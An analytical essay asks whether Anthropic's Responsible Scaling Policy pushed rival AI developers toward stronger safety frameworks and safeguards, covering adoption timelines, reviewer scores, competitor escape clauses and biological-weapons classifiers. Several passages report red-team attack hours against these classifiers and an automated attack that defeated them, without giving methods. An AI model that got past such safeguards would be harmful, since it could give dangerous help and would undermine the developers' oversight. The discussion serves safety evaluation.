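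A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows what follows if he is right. We keep two developers and µ = 1, but one of them ignores the danger and always chooses s = 0. The cautious developer does best with a safety level of 1/3. It wins only two times in nine, but its presence lowers the chance of disaster from certainty to about 93%. That figure is absurdly high because s = 0 guarantees a disaster whenever the reckless developer wins, so the direction of the change matters more than the level. A new entrant increases the danger if its rivals would be more careful with less competition, but when a rival already takes no precautions, a new entrant can only help.

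Karnofsky's defense depends on who the rivals are, and Wiblin pointed out that they have changed. In 2019 the main developers were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. The leaders of all three were noticeably worried about advanced AI, so each might have responded if another had slowed down. Karnofsky called this "directionally true", but he thought the slowdown would have been moderate, and less valuable than one today, because people were not doing much with the extra time. Still, Anthropic decided to compete in the years when coordination was most plausible, so a good argument for staying in the race in 2025 may be a weaker one for having entered it.

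He also has to explain why rivals who ignore Anthropic's warnings would copy its safeguards. He answers that some safeguards are not much of a burden, and that rivals compete for recruits, a pressure Amodei also counts on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, but now expects that some will do good things because they have committed employees, and that the rest will then try to match whatever outsiders can see. On this account, rivals can ignore a pause and still copy a classifier, but they will copy only the parts outsiders can see.

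Several people who replied to him thought that his view helps close off the route to a slowdown that he calls unavailable. One compared the old pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Carrying out a threat may benefit nobody when the moment comes, but if everyone believes the threat, it can prevent that moment from coming. On this argument, the commitment was supposed to stop the race before pausing would look pointless, so the fact that a pause would look pointless mid-race is no objection to it. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible promise from Anthropic would have worked, only that the actual promise's lack of credibility doesn't show that a credible one couldn't have worked.

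Another argued that political will is partly the developers' own responsibility, and that Amodei could increase it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. If every developer assumes that the others would not stop, none offers to, and none finds out whether the assumption was wrong. Karnofsky replied in the thread that he does not think a race is inevitable and that Anthropic may be able to make one less likely, depending on the circumstances. He had already said in the interview that he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and that this has little effect. He also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That gives Anthropic a reason to lead only if it eventually makes the proposal.

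A different group of critics also denies that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, but reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will", which holds only if building is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that it is, and argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If the prize is a system that its winner can't control, a company might do better to stop even if its rivals continue. Grace thus questions whether racing benefits even the racers, while Karnofsky thinks that the other players would refuse to cooperate.

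Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why an agreement is so difficult. She accepts that ordinary people face obstacles, but points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Four people can meet in one room, which makes the usual appeals to geopolitics and game theory less persuasive. But an agreement among them would not include the developers who see no danger, and Karnofsky's argument depends on those developers. In the interview he said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that they secretly wanted a slowdown. He has better access to them than most outsiders do. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage, which he acknowledges.

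### Quantities that separate the models

The most useful thing to measure is how much a safeguard burdens a developer, in extra computing, legitimate requests blocked, engineers' time and weeks added before a launch. If the burden stays high, developers are in something like the race Armstrong and colleagues modeled, and adding a careful competitor won't make the others careful. If Anthropic has reduced it for everyone, the race to the top has a mechanism that works even on rivals who don't care about safety. Reports of a low burden at Anthropic aren't enough to show this, because a rival with different products or less computing power may face a higher one.

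It also matters whether companies benefit from being safer. Buyers might ask for a safeguard before signing a contract, leave a supplier after a failure, or pay more for a model that is harder to misuse. Job candidates might turn down better offers to work at a safer company. These are the payoffs in the model of Askell and colleagues, and companies have records of most of them. A sale lost over safety would be much stronger evidence than a survey in which customers say they value it.

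How rivals react to a close competitor would distinguish the models of racing more directly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader spends less on precautions as its lead shrinks. If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt at least the cheaper precautions as Anthropic catches up, because it then competes more seriously for customers and staff. The difference would show in testing time per AI model, the share of computing power that goes to safety work, and the number of launches held back for safety reasons. It would help to compare periods when Anthropic was well behind with periods when it was level, although AI models also became more dangerous over those years, which gave every company another reason to test them.

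Evidence about replaceability comes from looking at where Anthropic got its resources. Its early employees had previous jobs and competing offers, and some of its investors could have backed OpenAI. If most of its staff would otherwise have built models elsewhere, Anthropic shifted work between companies more than it sped up the race. If many of them would have stayed out of the industry, or did only safety research until Anthropic hired them for something else, it is harder to dismiss the claim that Anthropic sped up the race.

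Karnofsky's view can also be tested. He predicts that when a leading developer slows down, the others carry on and try to take advantage. If one company delayed a launch and a rival then postponed its own, that would be evidence against his view, unless both delays had a common cause such as a government order or a chip shortage. It would be evidence for his view if the rival launched earlier than planned or tried to win over the slower company's staff and customers.

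## Published safety frameworks: who adopted them, when, and how strong they are

Anthropic's narrower claim is that its RSP encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies. Adoption shows only what companies are willing to put in writing, but it is worth checking first because the dates of the frameworks could refute the claim.

### The order of events

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three companies planned to test for much the same dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

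A few days after Google DeepMind's publication, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published one that month. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft the same month and finalized it in August.

| Date | Event | Months after the RSP |
|---|---|---|
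| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | 8 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework, xAI a draft | 17 |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks | 18 |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its final version | 23 |

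The count of twelve comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The total was the same a year later, when *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic. Most of the companies that have published a framework did so by the Paris deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one by late 2025, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

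Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its RSP. That is accurate for OpenAI but a stretch for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. In October 2023, about five weeks after the RSP appeared, OpenAI announced that it was working on a "risk-informed development policy". It may have reacted very quickly to Anthropic, or it may have started before the RSP came out. OpenAI's drafts from that summer could show which.

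Critics of the race to the top cite the 17 months Meta took to publish a safety framework as evidence that the race isn't fast. That is a fair complaint, especially since Meta released its Llama 3 models in the meantime, which anyone can download and Meta can't take back. Slow influence still counts, though, and the more serious problem for Anthropic is that Meta published its framework when the Seoul commitments required it to.

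### What else could have prompted the frameworks

Around the time Anthropic published the RSP, the British government was preparing for its November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did so before the summit. No rival published a framework before this request, so the request could in principle have contributed to all the rivals' frameworks.

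The request can't have been enough by itself. Meta received the same one as OpenAI and waited more than a year longer to publish a full framework. The RSP can't have been enough by itself either, since Meta could read it as easily as OpenAI could. Something else must explain why OpenAI moved in three months and Meta in 17. Most likely, OpenAI already employed people who wanted such a policy, which would fit Holden Karnofsky's view that companies do good things because of their committed employees.

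Anthropic or METR may also have influenced the British request. The government's guidance for the summit listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended practices, and the phrase is close to the RSP's name. If Anthropic helped put the idea there, it exerted some of its influence through the request. Anthropic deserves less credit if METR did, which is possible because METR was already pitching the idea.

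OpenAI published its framework too early for the Seoul commitments to explain it. Google DeepMind also published before the summit, but only by days, and Google, as a signatory, probably knew what it was about to promise. OpenAI's is therefore the only rival framework that clearly predates Seoul's influence, which makes it the best single piece of evidence from timing that Anthropic had a direct effect.

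The later frameworks look much more like responses to a common cause, the Paris summit deadline. METR described three frameworks in 2024 and counted twelve just after the deadline. Anthropic may still have influenced what those companies wrote. Williams and Freund believe that many of them modeled their frameworks on the RSP, and a company that has to produce an unfamiliar document by a fixed date has good reason to start from an existing one. If so, much of the content came from Anthropic or METR, even though the summit explains most of the timing.

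California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both date from the second half of 2025, by which time all twelve companies had published something. Companies could see European regulation coming before then, but none was legally required to have a framework, so the laws can explain later revisions better than the first versions.

### How independent reviewers score them

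The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

In their ideal framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a test result, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops. Hardly any of this exists in usable form. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

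Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. A company at the median could therefore nearly triple its score using only commitments that some competitor had already made. Anthropic would gain 17 points this way, so its rivals were ahead of it on a fair number of criteria.

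The gap between the best practice and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. This matters for the race to the top because governance includes some of the easiest measures to copy. Since its first version, the RSP has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named person in charge of carrying out the policy. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in every framework and found that only Anthropic had documented anything similar. Two years after the first RSP, no other company appeared to have copied this post, although it is distinctive and easy to create.

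Thirty-four percent is a low score, but the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents. The scores cover written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. A commitment also earns credit for being present, even if it is not especially good.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the evidence by their own judgment instead of a fixed formula, and the institute averaged the grades. The index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Both SaferAI and the index rank Anthropic first, but because of this overlap, the index's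 result adds less than a fully independent study would.

### Whether rivals have caught up

Six months earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all received the same grade for their frameworks. The five companies with published frameworks in the 2026 index moved as follows:

| Company | Frameworks grade, December 2025 | Frameworks grade, July 2026 | Change in grade points |
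|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | -0.3 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | +0.4 |
| xAI | D+ | D | -0.3 |

Over this half-year Anthropic pulled ahead of its two main competitors. Meta's grade rose as much as Anthropic's, so the gap between them did not change. These are the smallest changes that letter grades allow, though, and a single reviewer joining the panel or changing emphasis could cause one.

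Grades over a longer period give more support to the idea that the race to the top has worked. In the institute's first index, in 2024, Anthropic got an overall C and the other five companies got D+ or worse, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had scores of 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Those two had closed part of the gap by improving, and Anthropic's grade had not fallen. But overall grades cover much more than frameworks, and the institute has changed some of its indicators since 2024. Companies may also have learned what the graders look for.

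We also can't tell from the grades why any company improved. The Future of Life Institute observes that the five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so Meta could have improved its grade in response to regulators. To credit Anthropic, we would want evidence that Meta has adopted practices that Anthropic follows but the law doesn't require.

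Average scores can also hide losses. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A single revision can raise a company's score by expanding the section on risk modeling while also removing a promise to stop. Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026. Its grade went up even though the index's reviewers criticized it for giving up the pause commitment. The reviewers also praised its detailed definitions and its provision for outside review.

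### Permission to relax when rivals do

Several frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones. The idea is almost as old as the frameworks, since METR suggested an escape clause in 2023. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its version. The first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that if it lowered its requirements for this reason, it would press the US government to act.

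OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own. Anyone who sees OpenAI's first framework, published three months after the RSP, as evidence of Anthropic's good influence should also see this clause as evidence of its bad influence, though weaker evidence because the delay was longer. The alternative explanations are also similar. OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR, or its lawyers could have thought of it on their own, because any company in a race would want such a clause.

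One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found that "all the developers" think they need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't. The institute adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

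These clauses are dangerous in combination. Suppose five developers have strict frameworks and each may relax if any other does. A single developer without a framework can then release all five from their obligations without any of them breaking a commitment. The clauses also require each company to judge its rivals' safeguards, which it mostly can't see, and a company that wants to launch a product has an incentive to conclude that a competitor has been careless.

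The argument for escape clauses is that a rigid promise may do no good. If a reckless developer is about to release a dangerous model anyway, a careful one adds little danger by releasing a similar model and may lose influence by holding back. The wording of the clause determines whether it describes a real emergency or normal conditions in the AI industry, and Anthropic's 2024 wording was much closer to describing normal conditions.

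### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved the much harder task of protecting its models from theft by the most capable states to the second.

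Anthropic explains its reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision from April. It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It could instead have defined the higher safety levels, which were still undefined, so loosely that it could easily comply. In the February announcement, Anthropic said it had rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

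Some promises about pausing remain, and they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
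- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if it has to.

A third promise applies regardless of how capable the models are. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. This makes the race to the top a written rule, with Anthropic following a competitor's lead. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise.

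They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if other developers were lax. Now it begins with looser requirements and raises them if others are strict or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the old rule, all would start strict, and none would have a reason to relax until another did. If every developer adopted the new rule, all would start lax and wait for the others, unless one had a large enough lead to be obliged to go first. The starting point can therefore make a large difference to how strict companies end up being, even if they respond to one another in exactly the same way.

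Anthropic could reply that DeepSeek and Mistral already have no frameworks, so the old rule would have had the same result with more pretense. This reply is strongest if those companies are close enough to the frontier to threaten the leaders' position. If they are well behind, Anthropic and its main rivals could keep stricter rules for a while without losing the lead.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made its commitments conditional. Admitting the problem seemed better to them than keeping a promise the company would not honor. They also value two additions, a public Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and Risk Reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. When they wrote, no other frontier company was reporting on internal models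 in such a structured way.

They still had serious reservations. Anthropic had let people believe that the pause commitment was binding, and it will largely assess its own work under the new system. If it thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. They also feared that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

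Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic's list of promises omits the most likely situation, in which it has a close competitor with worse safeguards, and he presumes that the company would then simply proceed. He also objected that the new policy has no fixed requirements that a model must meet before release. It mostly calls for a "strong argument" where the old policy called for particular safeguards, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.

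This last objection becomes more serious if the race to the top works, because companies that copy version 3.0 will copy its discretion as well as its Risk Reports. A reader who trusts Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs, and Mowshowitz does not. He thought the new reporting would have some good effect on other developers, but that the old commitments had put more pressure on them. He expected the change to weaken commitments overall.

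It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's retreat has weakened other companies' frameworks. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, can't explain all of the weakening, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors ten months earlier. Anthropic's earlier loosening may have influenced OpenAI. A better test would be to check which parts of version 3.0 rivals adopted when they revised their frameworks after February 2026. If they dropped their remaining promises to pause and published no Risk Reports, Williams and Freund's fear would have come true.

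Anthropic has kept revising its own framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made explicit that the company may pause even when none of its promises requires it to. Version 3.2, from the same month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes. METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4. Anyone assessing whether rivals are following Anthropic's framework therefore has to specify the version.

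### Testing adoption against performance

A study of the chemical industry offers a way to test whether adopting a safety framework changes what companies do. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. To restore public trust, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to adopt a set of environmental and safety codes. Askell and colleagues mention the program as an example of self-regulation with a poor reputation, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) measured its performance.

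King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, which includes years before and after the program began. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can enjoy the reputation of belonging to a program without doing the work.

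The comparison with non-members revealed the problem. The program would have looked successful to anyone who only counted members, or who only tracked members' emissions while the whole industry was getting cleaner. The study shows that a program can be widely adopted and still bring no benefit. It doesn't show that AI frameworks are equally ineffective, since the RSP did lead Anthropic to build its jailbreak defenses.

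The 2026 index allows a crude version of the test because it grades "current harms" separately from frameworks. The harms grades cover safety benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things. When the letter grades are converted to points, the five companies with frameworks average about 1.5 and the four without average about 1.0. Most of this difference comes from Anthropic; the other four companies with frameworks average about 1.2. Meta and xAI have frameworks but received a D- and an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and both received a C-.

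So having a framework is a poor guide to how well a developer handles ordinary harms, at least among these nine companies. That is weaker evidence against frameworks than it looks, because they are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, and a company could take great care over biological weapons while handling user privacy badly. The grades also cover only one point in time, whereas King and Lenox compared rates of improvement. A company that adopted a framework because it had a bad record might still be improving quickly.

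A proper test would need data like the Toxics Release Inventory. Developers would have to report the same things in the same way, whether or not they had a framework, and for several years before and after adopting one. Useful measures would include the time an outside team needs to extract dangerous biological instructions from a model, the number of serious security breaches, and the length of testing before release. The comparison would also have to adjust for capability, as King and Lenox adjusted for plant size, because a weak model can be harmless without safeguards.

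Even with perfect data, nine or twenty companies are too few for the statistics that King and Lenox could use on a whole industry's plants. Researchers would do better to follow individual models, which are more numerous, and look for a jump in safeguards after a company adopts a framework. Testers can run an old model again, whereas nobody can go back and measure what a chemical plant emitted in 1988. For models that anyone can download, this requires only a copy. For Claude or ChatGPT, the developer would have to preserve both the model and the filters around it, and let outsiders attack both.

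## Safeguards in use: whether rivals match protections that cost money

A working safeguard is harder to fake than a safety framework. A company that only wants to look careful can publish a framework without building any safeguards. A filter on a released model uses computing power on every request and annoys some customers, and anyone with an account can try to get past it. If Anthropic pulls its rivals toward safer practices, the effect should appear in their products.

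A convincing case would need evidence that rivals added costly protections soon after Anthropic did and before any law required it, that outsiders found those protections about as hard to defeat as Anthropic's, and that rivals kept them when customers objected. A cheap filter that catches only clumsy requests could meet the conditions about timing and law, so strength and persistence matter more, though they are also harder to check.

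Protection against biological weapons is the best test so far, because four developers reported safeguards against the same danger between April and August 2025.

### The first biological safeguards

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the standard's two halves, one of which consists mainly of classifiers that step in when a conversation looks like serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It doesn't expect them to block single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also pays outsiders who find ways past them and uses what it learns to train better versions.

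The other half protects the model's weights from theft, using more than 100 security controls. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them at a limited speed would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing them while its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require ASL-3.

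| Date in 2025 | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Warns that its models are close to helping novices create known biological threats |
| February | xAI | Lists filters as a possible safeguard in its draft framework |
| April | OpenAI | Adds a monitor that can block answers to o3 and o4-mini |
| May | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| July | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and activates the matching safeguards |
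| August | Google DeepMind | Adds protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| August | xAI | Reports filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse |

Whether Anthropic came first depends on which of OpenAI's steps we compare with the activation of ASL-3. OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, with a monitor that checked for biological and chemical danger and could block the models' responses. The monitor's function is similar to that of Anthropic's classifiers. But OpenAI rated those models below "High", the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards before release. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that OpenAI first treated a model as High in July. That step is the closer match to activating ASL-3.

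Google DeepMind followed on August 1. Its tests had set off an early warning for biological and similar weapons, and its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists the steps it took in response, including measures to stop dangerous answers, monitoring of use, and limits on abusive accounts. The company had not decided whether the model had actually reached the dangerous level.

xAI was the least orderly. Fortune (2025) reported in July that it had launched Grok 4 without a safety report. The company published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) in August, and by November xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described input filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons.

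OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted without a legal duty. Google, which presumably knew the deadline, published its model card only one day before European obligations for the most capable models began to apply on August 2, 2025.

### Copying, or the same problem at the same time

OpenAI installed a monitor a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the activation can't have caused it. For that monitor, this rules out the simplest version of the claim that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

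OpenAI had also recognized the danger independently. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* said the company's models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected them to cross that line soon and was putting more money into safeguards. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 the same month and acknowledged a real possibility that its next models would need stronger protection. The two companies had reached nearly the same capability at nearly the same time, and each had relied on its own tests to detect it.

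OpenAI also drew on its own earlier work, describing the monitor on o3 as similar to one it had already used for image generation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version of the o3 safeguards before release. Government testers who work with several developers can also spread ideas among them without one company copying another.

Anthropic may still have had some influence, because rivals could have learned its plans before May. The RSP had described ASL-3 since 2023, and Anthropic had published research on its classifiers in January 2025. OpenAI's rule against releasing models above a certain level of risk also came from its first framework. If the RSP caused that framework, the RSP deserves some credit for the monitor. But the monitor isn't extra evidence of influence, because that credit depends on whether the RSP caused the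 framework.

July is a better place to look for copying. That month, OpenAI activated its High safeguards without proof that they were necessary, as Anthropic had done with its own two months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Google DeepMind also called its approach precautionary. By acting first, Anthropic may have made it awkward for the other two companies to use the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

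They may also have reached the same view because their tests were ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's announcement set off the work. OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and that early versions of its whole plan were already running on models such as o3. It could hardly have built all that in the few weeks since Anthropic's activation. The plan also included "egress controls", which limit the data leaving secure systems. These resemble Anthropic's bandwidth limit, but they are ordinary security practice, and OpenAI did not say that it restricts bandwidth.

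Simultaneous arrival therefore better explains the timing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic may still have influenced how strict the safeguards were, or how willing the companies were to act before they had proof, but nothing published so far can show how much.

xAI looks more like a company responding to pressure. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a February draft, had already listed input and output filters as safeguards it might use, so it didn't get the idea from ASL-3. But it released Grok 4 before explaining its protections, and explained them only after the press had noticed and three competitors had published theirs. By then European obligations had begun to apply too, so the pressure didn't have to come from competitors.

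### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what the four developers disclosed about their safeguards. OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence that these were fairly robust, though neither made a complete case that its models were safe. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing, and did not even say that its classifiers blocked bad answers. xAI did not explain what its "filters" were or how well they worked. It claimed that its models refused nearly all harmful requests even without the filters, a claim the paper calls dubious.

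The order of quality roughly fits Holden Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would match the parts outsiders can see. Anyone can see that a company has a filter, but finding out how strong it is takes skill and many hours.

Protection of the weights is even harder to compare. Google DeepMind aimed for the second of RAND's five security levels, a lower target than ASL-3's, which is to resist sophisticated attackers without state backing. OpenAI's position is less clear. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of that model's safeguards, objects that the company's standard for High security is vague and that outsiders could never disprove a claim to have met it.

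The published measurements of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters are hard to compare. A safeguard's measured strength can fall sharply when attackers improve, even if the company changes nothing. The AI Security Institute reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of attacks by people, with only one complete success. But the institute had by then defeated them with an automated attack, which it believed was the first to do so, according to its statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2*.

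OpenAI's figure instead measures the share of unsafe conversations that its monitor would block. Its testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the o3 monitor blocked all but four, or 98.7%. This is impressive, but the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after a block. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds after a little over fifty attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI uses human reviewers and account suspensions to stop people from trying so often. Much depends on those reviewers, and the 98.7% doesn't measure their performance. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the company needed "near perfection".

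Learning whether rivals have matched Anthropic's safeguards would require the same testers to spend the same number of hours trying to get the same kinds of dangerous help from each company's current product. The testers would also have to count how many harmless questions each product refuses, because a model that refused everything would give no dangerous help but would also be useless.

At least one of the companies that acted later won praise for it. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent "industry-leading" and praised the company for, among other things, acting before it had definitive evidence. Anthropic had done this two months earlier. If outsiders praise the second company to adopt a practice as warmly as the first, rivals have a reason to catch up, which helps the race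 to the top even when Anthropic doesn't get the credit.

### What the RSP did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky credits the RSP with Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, and his account is the best evidence that a written policy can produce a working safeguard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the work required beyond inventing the classifiers. Engineers had to build them into the systems that run Claude and keep them cheap and fast. Staff had to handle complaints, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure that other companies offering Claude on their platforms ran the same classifiers.

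Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated this work through regular meetings with many departments. Reviewers found no similar post at any other company in 2025, yet OpenAI still built a filter supported by decent evidence. So the post may have been Anthropic's way of solving a problem that OpenAI solved differently.

All this is about Anthropic, not the industry. Karnofsky doesn't show that OpenAI's filter would have been weaker if Anthropic had never written the RSP.

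Anthropic's work could also give rivals practical help by lowering the cost of safety. It found that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs, and it published a detailed report that it hoped other developers would use. A manager at another company who wanted similar protection could point to a leading product that already had it. However, no rival appears to have said that it used the report.

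Karnofsky's account of security is less encouraging. Some people at Anthropic thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. He believes the company probably met the weaker standard without its bandwidth limits. Since Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required, an outsider has little hope of judging whether a competitor has matched it.

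### Competitors with more permissive biology

In October 2026, Amodei defended the race to the top in an answer to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic business. According to Constantin, Amodei admitted that the company's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic.

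Amodei had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, but the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports his account. Anthropic released the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted at the time that the new safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a hostile essay from that month, complains that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. It asks readers to imagine a rule forcing every new model to be equally strict, which suggests that other companies' models were not as strict.

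In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which let Fable 5 answer more of the biology questions Anthropic considered harmless. The number passed to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The classifier still blocked much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, where answers could be used for either medicine or weapons, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for drug development.

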